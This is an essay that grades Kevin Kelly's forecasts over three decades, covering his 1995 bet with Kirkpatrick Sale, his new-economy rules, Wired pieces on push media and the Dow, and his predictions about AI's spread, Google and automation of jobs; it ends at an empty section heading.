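# How Kevin Kelly's predictions about technology and AI have turned out

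## Who Kelly is and how his forecasts can be scored

Kevin Kelly (born 1952) is an American writer and editor, best known as the founding executive editor of *Wired*, the technology magazine launched in 1993. Stewart Brand had hired him in 1983, and he came to *Wired* from *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine that grew out of Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*. In 1999 Kelly gave up the executive editor's job and took the title Senior Maverick. He has also been central to the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think ten thousand years ahead. His main books about the future are *Out of Control* (1994), *New Rules for the New Economy* (1998), *What Technology Wants* (2010) and *The Inevitable* (2016). His blog, *The Technium*, takes its name from his word for all technology as one self-organizing system. He has made forecasts about networks, the economy and artificial intelligence for more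 than thirty years, so many of them are now old enough to check.

Kelly predicts broad trends and does not claim to know which companies or gadgets will succeed. *The Inevitable* describes twelve forces that he expects to shape the next thirty years, such as "cognifying", by which he means adding cheap machine intelligence to existing things. He thinks the general direction of each force is more or less inevitable, but the particular products are not. His usual example is that the telephone was inevitable but the iPhone was not. He also relies heavily on history. In a podcast interview with Dan Shipper, published as Every's *Transcript*, he said that the best people he knew on the future were also great historians. He had been reading about the early days of electricity to help him think about AI, he said, because people could use electricity long before they knew what it was.

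Predicting general directions rather than particular products is sensible, but it makes many of Kelly's claims very hard to prove wrong. For example, he forecast that every surface will turn into a screen. If a company selling screens for bathroom mirrors went bankrupt, that wouldn't refute the forecast, and if most surfaces were still blank in 2030, it could still come true later. Virtual reality is a real example of this problem. Kelly told Shipper that he saw Jaron Lanier's VR system in about 1987, decided it was the future, and has been surprised ever since by how slowly it has spread. To his credit, he counts this as a mistake. But he also said that VR may be waiting for a technical breakthrough like the one large language models gave AI, and someone who had predicted only that VR would spread eventually could say that it just hasn't happened yet.

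### A way to score them

The order of the steps matters because it is much harder to decide honestly what would have counted as failure once you know what happened.

1. Find the original wording and its date, and ignore later paraphrases, including the forecaster's own.
2. Decide what kind of claim it is. A dated forecast says that something will be true by a stated year. A directional forecast says where a trend is heading, without a date or a number. A limit forecast says that something will not happen, or will happen only slowly; Kelly's attack on "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems quickly, leads him to several of these.
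3. Write down what would count as failure.
4. Ask whether informed people disagreed at the time. A forecast that everybody shared may well be true, but it is poor evidence of foresight.
5. Give a verdict. A forecast is a *hit* if it came true as worded, a *partial* if a substantial part of it did, and a *miss* if it did not. It is *open* if its date has not come, and *unscoreable* if no evidence could settle it as worded.

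Without steps like these, a poor record can look excellent. The engineer Dan Luu graded old predictions by several well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86 percent accuracy. That figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the same list and got 7 percent. He also checked the claim that the designer Buckminster Fuller foresaw Bitcoin. Fuller had talked in an interview about a future accounting system in which wealth was really energy, and people connected this to Bitcoin because mining it uses energy. Luu found that the system Fuller described doesn't resemble Bitcoin.

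Vagueness is the more common problem with a writer like Kelly. Luu could not grade John Naisbitt, who wrote the bestseller *Megatrends*, because his predictions read like horoscopes, though some of the chapters seem quite good if you read them only for the general idea. The physicist Michio Kaku often wrote that something "may" happen, which is true whether it happens or not. Safe predictions are a separate problem, because they can be precise. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, and explained that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and takes the other side of other people's bad bets. Caplan's predictions were correct, but they don't show that he can see further ahead than anyone else, which is what people usually want to know about a futurist.

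### The bet with Kirkpatrick Sale

One of Kelly's forecasts did have a judge. In 1995 Kelly interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale for *Wired*. Sale had just published a sympathetic history of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early 1800s, which ended by warning that industrial civilization would crumble within a few decades. Kelly asked him to name a year. Sale later recalled, in CounterPunch's *2020* (2019), that he had given no thought to when it would happen and blurted out 2020 because it sounded familiar from eye tests and seemed far away. Kelly then pulled out a check for $1,000 to bet that Sale was wrong.

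Elon University keeps the exact terms in a database of old predictions. Kelly bet that in 2020 "we're not even close to the kind of disaster you describe", and he defined that disaster as "a convergence of three disasters". Sale had just told him how to recognize each of them:

- The first was "global currency collapse". Sale said that the dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless, and the dislocation many times worse than in the Depression.
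- The second was "significant warfare between rich and poor". Sale expected the poorest fifth or so of society to rise in rebellion, and poor nations to rise against rich ones.
- The third was "environmental disasters of some significant size". Sale's examples were an Australia made unlivable by the ozone hole, and an Africa made unlivable, from the Sahara to South Africa, by new diseases that deforestation had uncovered.

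This is a dated forecast that something will *not* happen. Kelly would lose if all three disasters had arrived by 2020 or, because of the phrase "not even close", if the world had come near to that. Not everyone thought the answer was obvious. Sale bet nearly everything in his checking account against Kelly, and traders on Foresight Exchange, a play-money prediction market, for a time gave Sale about one chance in four.

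William Patrick, who edited both men's books, held the checks and gave his ruling on the last day of 2020. *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) includes the full ruling. Patrick kept close to the wording of the bet and scored it like a boxing match.

Patrick gave the environment round to Sale. With fires, floods, melting ice caps, the worst hurricane season and the warmest year on record, he thought it hard to deny that the world was at least "close to" global environmental disaster. He easily gave the economy round to Kelly because, even in a pandemic, the leading currencies were fine, unemployment was a problem but not a crisis, and the Dow had recently reached 30,000. He found the war between rich and poor much harder to judge. The huge economic gains in China and India counted against Sale. The evidence in Sale's favor was the part that economic unrest may have played in terrorism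 and the long wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia, the displaced blue-collar workers who turned to Donald Trump, and the riots in the United States and Europe. Patrick called that round a toss-up with an edge to Sale.

Sale was slightly ahead on points. Kelly won because the bet was on a convergence, which Patrick took to mean that all three disasters had to happen, and there was no sign of the economic one. This requirement made the bet much harder for Sale to win. If each disaster had an even chance of happening, and none made another more likely, he would win one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Sale thought the three were tightly connected, which would improve his odds, but they could never be better than the odds of the least likely disaster. If the bet had required only two of the three, Sale might well have won on Patrick's scores. This is why Patrick called Kelly's win "a squeaker, and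 not much cause for celebration."

The blogger Rad Geek (2021) argued in *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* that Patrick was too kind to Sale, and that none of the three disasters had happened by the measures Sale gave in 1995. More than 25 million people were living in Australia, which was supposed to have become unlivable, and 1.3 billion in Africa. Extreme poverty and global inequality had both fallen since 1995. Kelly had made much the same case to Patrick before the ruling, though he allowed that the environmental prediction was "half-true" if one was generous, and that Covid-19 was the strongest evidence for it. Rad Geek seems right about Sale's measures. But the sentence Kelly and Sale bet on mentions only environmental disasters of "some significant size", and by that standard Patrick's first round is easy to defend. Kelly and Sale agreed to this loose sentence after a conversation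 full of much stricter examples, and never said which standard would count.

Both men also misremembered the bet's terms a little, each in his own favor. In a short history of betting printed with Baer, Baker and colleagues' *Long Bets* (2002), Kelly described the third condition as problems that "render whole continents unlivable". That comes from Sale's examples and is much harder to meet than "some significant size". When Sale retold the story in CounterPunch, he added the dollar losing its place as the world's reserve currency to the economic collapse, and global warming and melting ice packs to the environmental one. Even so, he conceded in late 2019 that the collapse hadn't come yet.

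Sale did not concede after the ruling. "I cannot accept that I lost", he told the journalist Steven Levy, in remarks that Rad Geek quotes. He said the trajectory of disasters put the world much closer to his prediction than to Kelly's. That argument fails because a trajectory is about what happens next and the bet was about 2020, but the word "close" in the bet left room for it. Kelly admitted this, calling the word "a poor choice of words for a bet" and completely arbitrary, and said he would not have allowed it if they had written the terms out properly. He had meant that nobody looking around in 2020 would be in any doubt. Kelly answered Sale's refusal by saying that it had been a gentleman's bet and that Sale was a cad. By one account, Sale relented about a year later and agreed to pay $2,000.

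Kelly's bet with Sale counts as a hit, but it may not be strong evidence of his foresight. He won it the way Caplan wins bets, by taking the other side of an extreme claim. Kelly said at the time that he was betting on his optimism, and he wrote in 2002 that the result would lend credence to his ideology or to Sale's. But he would also have won if the world had got by without making any progress.

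Kelly then offered Sale double or nothing: $2,000 that the world would not be "anywhere near collapse" in another 25 years, in 2045. ("Anywhere near" restates the earlier "close" in different words.) Sale did not accept. With the offer, Kelly made some much bolder forecasts. He expects 25 years of unprecedented progress and prosperity, after which poverty will be rare and a middle-class life normal. He also expects that war between nations will be rare, that renewables will supply the bulk of our energy and slow climate warming, and that lifespans will keep getting longer. All of these forecasts are open until 2045. The energy forecast should be fairly easy to judge if "bulk" means more than half. Judging the poverty forecast will depend on how poverty is defined, which Kelly did not specify. The world could avoid collapse without any of these forecasts coming true, so even a second win against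 Sale would have left most of what Kelly believes about 2045 untested.

Kelly knew how to make forecasts easier to score. In 2002 he and Brand had started the Long Bets Foundation, which, as Baer and colleagues reported, helps bettors word their bets clearly, asks them to argue their positions in public and settles any dispute at the end. Its bets are at even odds, with no partial wins. Kelly wrote then that public wagers "sharpen logic, filter out the halfhearted", and he was surely right, but most of his own forecasts are in books and essays, where nobody bet against him. Even the interview with Sale contains a forecast of this kind. Elon University records Kelly saying in it that people will choose technology and civilization "in the end", and that the Luddites "will be left behind". This forecast gives a direction but no deadline and no test of being left behind, so it can't be scored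 as worded.

### Who has reviewed his record

Kelly is not among the eleven entries on Luu's list of scored predictors. Eight are futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, and all of them did badly. The others, who include Bill Gates and the old Microsoft leadership, are people Luu remembered as having been right, and he warns that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. No one else seems to have done a full independent scoring of Kelly either, though it is hard to be sure. Patrick and Rad Geek judged a single bet. Elon University's entries on Kelly record the wording, date and source of what he said in 1995, which is very useful for the first step of scoring, but they include no verdicts.

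Two of Luu's general findings bear on Kelly. People who apply a few big ideas to every subject mostly predicted badly, whether or not the ideas were correct, and Kelly is certainly a man of big ideas. But the poor predictors also tended never to examine their mistakes, and Kelly looks better than most of them in that respect. In 2026 he published a review of *Out of Control*, and when Shipper asked him what he had learned about the future, he first thought of all the places he had been wrong. Besides VR, he named eBay, because he couldn't see who would want to buy things at auction, and Bitcoin, which he didn't expect to amount to much. He had also expected blockchains, the shared ledgers behind such currencies, to find plenty of uses outside finance.

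These are memories without the original words or dates, so they can't go through the steps above. A forecaster's own list of mistakes is also unlikely to be a fair sample. But Kelly did change his mind about robots as a result. He told Every that VR was slow because it has to work with eyes, heads and bodies, and that for similar reasons he now expects robots to take "a lot longer than people think". That is a limit forecast without a date.

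## Forecasts about networks and the economy

In his 1995 argument with Sale, Kelly defended the view of technology he had set out the year before in *Out of Control*. Sale thought of machines as centralized, uniform and passive. Kelly replied, in remarks also archived by Elon University, that this described the 1950s very well. He said such technology "is being superseded" by technology that is modeled on biology and is decentralized, interactive and "irregular on demand". Much of what he later predicted about networks and business grew out of this idea.

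### Growing systems from the bottom up

The central claim of *Out of Control* is that the best way to make a complex system is to grow it. You start with simple parts that already work, let them interact and build upward, without a central command that understands the whole. In a beehive, for example, no bee knows very much, but the colony can find food and choose a new home. Scientists call such abilities emergent because they belong to the group and not to any of its members.

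In *Still Out of Control* (2021, updated May 2026), Kelly finds nothing to retract from *Out of Control* except typos, though he regrets the book's title, which sounds negative. He calls the absence of social networks and the news "a huge oversight" and would now add a chapter on the ecology of information. He would also give several chapters to neural networks, which he mentioned only briefly.

Kelly judges the science more harshly than the book. Around 1990 nobody knew how to build a system that raises its own complexity, how to make evolving programs evolve better ways of evolving, or how to measure complexity. Kelly says he would have guessed then that at least one of the field's big questions would be answered by now, and none has been. By his own account that guess was wrong, though he is recalling it decades later. He also admits that the book's examples still work partly because the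 field has moved less than he expected.

He says neural networks are the exception, and he calls the large language models built from them "a perfect example" of what he wrote about. This is about half right. A neural network consists of a very large number of simple units, and training gradually adjusts the connections between them until the network predicts text well. Abilities such as translating French or summarizing a contract emerge from this process without anyone writing rules for them. But training is also centrally directed, because a single measure of error, which the developers choose, guides every adjustment. Control of the leading models is centralized too, since a few heavily funded companies build them, decide what goes into them and run them in enormous data centers.

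Kelly writes that complete decentralization may not take you all the way, but that the bottom-up approach "is usually the best way to start". With that qualification, it is hard to think of a successful technology that would count against him. Language models fit his theory, but he says they worked much better than anyone predicted, which means he did not forecast them either. What he told Sale in 1995 was partly right. Technology did become far more interactive and far better at treating people differently, but control over it did not become decentralized.

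### Networks, monopolies and free goods

Kelly planned a chapter on the economy for *Out of Control* but dropped it because the book was already too big. He later wrote a separate book on the subject, *New Rules for the New Economy* (1998), which offers ten rules of thumb for a world where chips and cheap communication connect everything. It came out late in the dot-com boom, the surge of investment in internet companies that ended in the crash of 2000, so readers could test its rules almost at once.

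Most of the rules depend on increasing returns. A network becomes more useful to each member as other people join, which attracts more members, so whoever is ahead tends to get further ahead. Kelly illustrates this with a group of friends. Four people have 12 links between them, counting each direction separately, five have 20 and six have 30. In general, *n* people have *n* × (*n* − 1) links, which is close to *n*² when *n* is large. Using *n*², a phone company that grows from 10 customers to 11 gains 10 percent more customers but about 21 percent more possible calls (121 against 100).

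Kelly called this growth "exponential", but conceded in a footnote that the correct word is quadratic. With 20 members, *n*² is 400, while a quantity that doubles with each new member passes a million. *The Biggest Myth of the New Economy*, published in the magazine strategy+business, identifies the exponential claim as that myth. Even *n*² probably overstates a network's value, because it treats all possible links as equally valuable, and most people with a phone will never want to call most of the others.

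But Kelly's forecast doesn't depend on the exact formula. He expected markets where the winner takes most, and wrote that the network economy "will breed mono-sellers with great fertility", meaning single dominant suppliers. Google in search and Facebook in social networking fit that description, so this forecast is a hit. It wasn't unusual in 1998, since Microsoft was already the standard example and Kelly took the theory from the economist Brian Arthur. He was less right about how such companies would behave. He thought that networks push prices down even when there is only one seller, and that the real danger was stifled innovation. Google's search engine is free to use, but a US federal judge who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly also found that it could raise the price of its text ads without worrying about competitors.

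One of Kelly's rules was that prices fall. He reported that each doubling of an industry's total output cuts the cost per unit by about 20 percent, so that after ten doublings a product costs about a tenth of what it did. He expected basic telephone service to be "essentially free" soon, and internet calling has proved him right. He also said that a transistor would cost a nanocent, a billionth of a cent, in 2003. At that price, the 55 million transistors in a Pentium 4 of the time would have cost about a twentieth of a cent, but the chip sold for more than $100. He may only have meant "almost nothing", but as worded his prediction was too low by a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

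Kelly's boldest rule was to give things away. Netscape spent $30 million on the first copy of its Navigator browser and $1 on the second. Each extra copy in use made the others more valuable, so it made sense to give the browser away and sell something else. Free products also attract attention, which Kelly thought was the only thing becoming scarce. Google and Facebook built two of the largest businesses in the world this way, so the rule deserves to count as a successful prediction.

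Kelly's advice was much less useful for telling good companies from bad ones. He told readers that the next Netscape or Microsoft was already running and giving its product away, and that they should find it and "hitch your wagon to their star". In a sense he was right, because Google was then a free search engine at Stanford, but plenty of companies with no way of making money were also giving things away. He also defended internet companies that went public before they had any profits. Skeptics saw greed and hype, and they were right about many of these companies. Kelly replied that attention and community have to come before cash, which was true of Amazon.

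Kelly's advice about openness has the most mixed record. "Sooner or later closed systems have to open up, or die", he wrote, and he was willing to bet that America Online, WebTV and the Microsoft Network would move entirely onto the open web or disappear. That forecast was a hit. He also wrote that Apple, by refusing to license its operating system, had guaranteed "its eventual eclipse" by more open rivals. That forecast was a miss, because Apple became one of the most valuable companies in history by selling the iPhone, whose software it does not license. The best defense of Kelly's general rule is that he judged openness by how easily outsiders can add to a system, and outsiders have written many iPhone apps. But Apple decides which apps to allow, so the rule is a partial hit.

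One forecast in the book is still open. Kelly wrote that within a generation, "two at the most", people with real manufacturing jobs would be as rare as farmers, at less than a few percent. This is less daring than it sounds because, by his estimate, only 4.5 percent of American workers were on the factory floor in 1998. He put manufacturing at 18 percent of employment and thought three quarters of those people did office work.

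In *What Should We Have Learned from the Collapse of the New Economy*, the media scholar Dave Karpf thinks Kelly's rules are little more than food for thought and that a few openly contradict each other. He also disputes Kelly's claim that wealth comes from innovation, not optimization, because Google, Apple and Amazon became so profitable by optimizing. Much of this criticism is fair, but Kelly's account of increasing returns has held up better. Kelly quoted Arthur on companies that take over "more and more threads of the web of technology", which describes all three firms well.

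Ten years after the book came out, Kelly declined to retract a single word of it in *New, New Rules for the New, New Economy* (2008). He added that he had avoided the dot-coms, "never even mentioned them", and had not talked about the stock market. But the book mentions Netscape and Yahoo and defends selling shares in unprofitable internet companies.

### The browser and the Dow

Two of Kelly's *Wired* articles from the boom are much easier to judge. *PUSH!* (Kelly and Wolf, March 1997) predicted that the web browser was "about to croak". It argued that people were tired of clicking to find things and that "push media" would bring the content to them. Its main example was PointCast, a program that showed news and advertising on idle computers' screens and had been downloaded 1.7 million times.

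The browser did not die, so that prediction was clearly wrong. Lefkowitz (2003), in *An Apologia for Push*, used the article as his example of a colossally bad idea and recalled its premise as the Web being "killed off forever", which overstates what it said. Kelly and Wolf correctly forecast that web pages would multiply, reaching a billion by 2000, and Google announced an index of that size in June 2000. They also said that the browser would survive inside other programs, as a "subsumed function and occasional option". Many phone apps now have a built-in browser, but the ordinary browser is still much more than an occasional option.

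Their examples have proved more accurate than their headline. They imagined a device on your wrist that chimes when the road home is congested and suggests a restaurant where you can wait. They wrote that you wouldn't choose whether to turn push media on, "only whether to turn them off", which is how notifications work on a new phone. As a description of notifications and feeds, the forecast is a partial rather than a hit, because they said push was coming even faster than the Web had. A year later, according to *The former next great thing*, an essay from about 2004, *Wired* was pointing to e-mail newsletters as the successful form of push. The kottke.org post *Gary Wolf on The Return of Push* said that nothing was really being pushed but that the part about personalization "was right on".

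*The Roaring Zeros* (September 1999) asked what would happen if the boom continued for another twenty years, a condition Kelly called ultraprosperity. Karpf calls the article a prediction with plausible deniability built in, which is true of much of it. Kelly wrote that there "could be" a federal budget surplus in the trillions in 2020. The government ran a deficit of about $3 trillion that year, but the claim can't be scored because Kelly gave it only as a possibility.

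Kelly was more definite about the Dow Jones index of leading American shares. He wrote that it "will soar past the 50,000 mark" by the end of the next decade, and that "barring total disaster, by the year 2025 the Dow will hit 100,000". The Dow first reached 10,000 on March 29, 1999 (Austin, *Here's What We Were Doing When the Dow Hit 10,000*, 2016), which is a convenient baseline for these forecasts.

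| By the end of | Kelly's figure | Actual level | Yearly growth he implied | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50,000 | about 11,600 | 15% | 1% |
| 2025 | 100,000 | about 48,000 | 9% | 6% |

Both forecasts were wrong, the first badly so. The index still hadn't reached 20,000 when Austin was writing in December 2016. Kelly had also asked readers to imagine it at 30,000 in four years, but it took twenty-one. By then, Patrick was counting the 30,000 figure in Kelly's favor in the bet with Sale.

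Kelly should have seen from his own assumptions that even the boom he hoped for would not be enough to support his forecast for the Dow. He expected the economy to grow by about 4 percent a year. With 2 percent inflation, it would grow by 6 percent a year in dollars, while the Dow grew by 15 percent. After almost twelve years, shares would be about two and a half times as expensive relative to the economy as they were in early 1999, when they were already very expensive.

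His other figures for ordinary Americans were mostly too high. He pictured an average household income of $150,000 in 2020, but the actual figure was a little under $100,000. He came closest on share ownership, which he expected to rise from about 45 percent of Americans to a clear majority by 2010. The Federal Reserve's survey of family finances found that about half of families owned shares that year, so this forecast counts as partly correct.

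### Access, screens, tracking and virtual reality

By 2016 Kelly had mostly stopped making numerical predictions. He told Business901, in *Can Kevin Kelly Predict the Future?* (2016), that the twelve forces in *The Inevitable* were directions for the next 20 to 30 years, so they can't be fairly given a final verdict before 2036. Four of the forces, not counting AI, have enough evidence for a preliminary assessment.

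Kelly predicts that people will own less and subscribe to more. "For most things in daily life, accessing will trump owning", he writes in a passage that downes.ca reproduces. The summary on the State Library of Queensland's page for *The Inevitable* is set in 2046, when you don't own a car "or much of anything else". He was right about films and music, but Netflix and Spotify already offered them by subscription before the book came out, so the real test is physical things. Kelly told Smithsonian, in *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, that summoning an Uber is in many ways better than having a car to park and repair. Ten years later, the great majority of American households still own a car. Uber drivers also usually have to own or lease their cars, so some of this trend only changes who owns the car. The prediction is still open, and it is behind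 schedule outside digital media.

His forecast that every surface will become a screen is also almost impossible to refute. He made a more interesting claim to Smithsonian, that we are turning from "People of the Book" into "People of the Screen", with moving images replacing text at the center of culture. The rise of short video since then supports him. But the biggest new technology of the past few years is the AI chatbot, which people mostly use by reading and typing, so this claim is partly right so far.

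In July 2016, Kelly predicted that "everything that can be tracked will be tracked" and that people will accept it because "vanity trumps privacy", according to a summary of his talk, *The Next 30 Digital Years*. No one can check "everything", but tracking has increased, as he expected. Watches that measure your heartbeat all day are now ordinary, and companies collect far more data about people than they did then. It was also a safe prediction three years after Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance. In a lecture in Japan, *Kevin Kelly's "12 Laws That Will Shape the Future" (Part 2)*, he proposed a remedy called "covigilance", under which anyone who tracks you has to let you track them back, but little has come of it.

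In an undated interview from the years after the book came out, Kelly told Big Think that virtual reality (VR) was "likely to become the social platform within five years". He had good reasons. VR goggles work on a part of the brain that ordinary screens don't reach, so people standing safely in a room are too frightened to step onto a virtual plank. He had also found other people the most absorbing thing in any virtual world. But the forecast was wrong, and social media stayed on phones. He had also given VR five years in the 1980s, and in Mission's *Entering the Mirror World* he blames that first failure on price, because a system then cost a million dollars. By the time of the second forecast, smartphone parts had made headsets cheap, but they still didn't catch on.

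Kelly's latest candidate for the next big platform is augmented reality, which lays digital images over the real world. In March 2019 *Wired* published his article "AR Will Spark the Next Big Tech Platform—Call it Mirrorworld", and he told Mission that smart glasses would be "the next platform after smartphones". Neither forecast has a deadline, but "next" implies that no other platform will come first. AI chatbots reached a mass public while smart glasses were still a niche product, so the forecast was wrong about the order. Glasses may yet catch on, perhaps because of the AI inside them, and Kelly told Big Think that there would be "no VR without AI".

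## Forecasts about the spread of AI and its effect on work

Kelly's main forecast about AI is that people will add it to almost everything, as they once added electricity. He calls this cognification. In 2009 the website Edge asked a group of thinkers what would change everything, and Kelly (2009) answered in *A New Kind of Mind* that cheap AI, available everywhere, would do so. It didn't have to be smarter than a person, or even resemble one. People would use it to cure cancer, but the real disruption would come from putting it into vending machines, shoes and tax returns. He expected it to develop on the web, with a billion users training it, and thought people wouldn't recognize it as intelligence at first.

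Kelly developed the idea in an October 2014 *Wired* article about three breakthroughs in AI. He wrote that the coming AI would look like Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. It would be cheap, reliable and "supremely boring", and people would buy as much intelligence as they needed. He reused much of the article in *The Inevitable* two years later. In a TED talk from about the same time as the book, *How AI can bring on a second Industrial Revolution*, he explained cognification with a water pump. A farmer with a hand pump could add electricity to make an electric pump, and can now add AI to make a smart pump. Kelly said that doing this a million times with different things would bring about a second industrial revolution.

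### Why AI had started to work

An excerpt from the book, *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* (2016), sets out Kelly's three reasons why AI was finally succeeding after sixty years:

- **Cheap parallel computing.** A neural network needs a huge number of small calculations at the same time, but a typical processor could do only one at a time. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, do many at once. In 2009 Andrew Ng's team at Stanford realized that these chips could run neural networks, and cut a calculation of several weeks to a day.
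- **Large amounts of data.** A child needs about a dozen examples to tell cats from dogs, and a machine needs far more. The web supplied them.
- **Better algorithms.** Researchers stack a network in layers, so that one layer might pick out an eye and the next might combine two eyes with a nose. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton found a way to make this kind of learning much faster.

Kelly expected AI to keep improving for as long as these trends continued. The trends continued and AI improved, so his prediction was correct, though many AI researchers would have said the same in 2014. If anything, he was too cautious, since he imagined Google having 100 times more computing power after ten years, and the computing used to train a leading model grew by far more than that.

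### Buying AI like electricity

The commercial part of the forecast has held up best. Kelly told his TED audience that they could already buy AI from Google at six cents for 100 hits. Developers now usually pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. According to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), customers were putting nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's service for developers in October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day. Most ordinary users have a free chatbot or pay a flat monthly fee, but for businesses AI is a metered service, and this forecast is a hit.

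Kelly also predicted that two or three large companies would dominate the business, because an AI that more people use gets smarter and so attracts more users. He was partly right. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) now have the strongest public models. But OpenAI didn't exist when he made the prediction, and Anthropic was founded in 2021. If having the most users had been decisive, neither could have caught up with Google. Anyone can also download and run good models without paying an AI provider.

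Kelly's best-known line about AI is his forecast that the business plans of the next 10,000 startups would be "Take X and add AI." This was clearly right, but it was a safe prediction, because by his own figures investors had put more than $2 billion into 322 AI companies the year before. The formula also describes the companies that failed. His main example of a useful AI was IBM's Watson, which correctly identified from his symptoms that he had once had giardia, and he wrote that "Watson really works". IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

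Kelly was wrong to predict that AI would be almost invisible. The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, has more than a billion monthly users, and ChatGPT was famous within weeks of its release in 2022. People know when they are talking to a chatbot, and many of them argue with it or ask it for marriage advice. Plenty of AI does work unnoticed, in spam filters for example, and chatbots may one day seem ordinary too. But Kelly said that people wouldn't recognize AI as intelligence at first, and that can't come true later.

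Kelly also predicted in 2014 that within ten years, 99 percent of the AI you dealt with, "directly or indirectly", would be narrow specialists. History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World* reproduces the passage. The percentage can't be checked, because nobody can count all the AI that people deal with indirectly. But one of his examples was software that could translate any language into any other "but do little else", and by his own later account, translation software turned out not to be so specialized. Ten years after the prediction, in a memo he republished as *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), he wrote that the inventors of today's language models had been trying to build translation software and were completely surprised when it began to reason.

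### Google's main product

Kelly's clearest dated forecast about AI is also in the 2014 article: "By 2024, Google's main product will not be search but AI." Quotewise, a website that collects quotations, has the same sentence with 2026 as the date, without naming the source. The later date would fit *The Inevitable*, published in 2016, and would mean that Kelly gave himself ten years both times. This was a bolder forecast than "take X and add AI", since most people thought of Google as a search company. Kelly got the idea from Google co-founder Larry Page. At a party in about 2002, he asked Page what the point was of another free search engine, and Page said that they were really making an AI.

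Kelly didn't define "main product", but he mentioned that search brought in 80 percent of Google's revenue, so revenue is a reasonable first measure. By that measure, the 2024 version of his prediction was wrong, because search still brought in more than half the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that year, far more than anything else did.

The 2026 version is closer. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives these figures for July to September, along with growth rates that imply roughly what the shares were a year earlier.

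| | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Share of Alphabet's revenue | Share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and other | $63.35 billion | 50% | about 55% |
| Cloud | $30.71 billion | 24% | about 15% |

Search still brings in twice as much revenue as cloud, which sells AI and ordinary computing to businesses. If both kept growing at last year's rates, cloud would overtake search around the end of 2027. But cloud revenue doubled in the past year, which is hard to repeat, and some of that revenue has little to do with AI.

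The number of users is more favorable to Kelly. The Gemini app now has nearly as many users as the 1.2 billion he gave for search in 2014. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes Google's AI-written summaries, its conversational AI Mode and traditional search as becoming one product. Kelly could fairly call this product AI, but his forecast was "not search but AI", and Google's biggest product is now both. Taken together, these measures make the 2026 version of his forecast partly correct.

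Kelly was less accurate about how Google would develop its AI. He wrote that Google was using search to improve its AI, rather than AI to improve search. Each time someone searched for "Easter Bunny" and clicked on the most Easter Bunny-looking picture, he argued, they taught the AI what an Easter bunny looks like. He predicted that after another ten years of this, Google would have "an unrivaled AI".

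Developers train language models mainly on an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, then refine them with examples and ratings from people and with practice on problems that have checkable answers. So people did train the AI, but mainly by writing things. Their clicks on search results matter very little, which is why OpenAI could release ChatGPT without owning a search engine and leave Google to catch up. Kelly's 2009 answer was closer to the truth, because in it he described the AI as partly made of "all past human learning".

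AI now seems to help search more than search helps AI. In *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Kanchwala reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI features with the fastest growth in search queries in five years.

### Robots and occupations

Kelly made his boldest forecast about work in *Better Than Human*, published in *Wired* in December 2012. Two hundred years ago, 70 percent of American workers lived on farms, and automation has since eliminated all but 1 percent of their jobs. Kelly (2012) predicted that by 2100 automation would also replace 70 percent of the occupations that people had in 2012.

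This forecast is open until 2100, and it will be harder to judge than it looks because the 70 percent on farms was a share of workers, while the forecast is about a share of occupations. Farming is still an occupation, so someone who counted only occupations would have missed most of the change Kelly described. Machines have completely eliminated few occupations, such as elevator operator. If Kelly meant that machines will do 70 percent of the work people did in 2012, the forecast is much more plausible.

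Kelly predicted that robots would first spread from assembly lines to warehouses, fruit picking, pharmacies, cleaning and highway trucking. He expected software to keep moving into office work, and warned doctors, lawyers, architects, reporters and "even" programmers that their routine tasks could be automated. The warning to programmers now looks very accurate. Physical work has been automated more slowly, and people still pick most fruit and clean most toilets. Kelly also compared Baxter, a $22,000 factory robot that a worker could train by moving its arms, to the first PC, but Baxter's maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018.

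Kelly also wrote in 2012 that driverless cars and trucks would become ubiquitous "in the coming years". They are still far from ubiquitous, although robot taxis carry passengers in several cities. By 2025 he was more cautious. Leyden reports in *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI* that Kelly speculated that long-haul trucking on interstate highways would probably be automated within 25 years, with people still handling the hardest city driving.

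*Better Than Human* also predicts, more reassuringly, that new jobs will replace the old ones. Kelly expected "trip optimizers" to fine-tune traffic, analysts to explain people's self-tracking data and "robot nannies" to keep their bots running. At TED he went further and said that robots would create more jobs than they took. In 2025 he told Leyden he was very confident that there would be millions of new jobs, including "AI whisperers", who would be the equivalent of today's programmers. Some new kinds of job will almost certainly appear, so predicting that is weak evidence of foresight. The claim that new jobs will outnumber the lost ones is much more interesting, but it has no date and nobody can yet say whether it is true.

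Two centuries of automation have not left most people without work, which supports Kelly's view. But displaced farmers and their children could move into factories and offices because machines couldn't yet do that work. If AI learns new tasks as fast as people invent them, displaced workers may have no similar jobs to move into. Kelly saw this problem and wrote that robots would later take over each of the new vocations too, and that people would keep finding new things for robots to do. This prediction may describe how people would stay busy, but it doesn't explain why anyone would pay them for it.

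Kelly also expected people to earn more by working with machines than by competing with them. His favorite evidence was chess, where teams of people and computers won 53 games in a 2014 tournament, while computers alone won 42. Since then chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. In most jobs a person still adds a lot, and Kelly admitted to Leyden that he didn't know whether this would last.

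### How many jobs AI has taken

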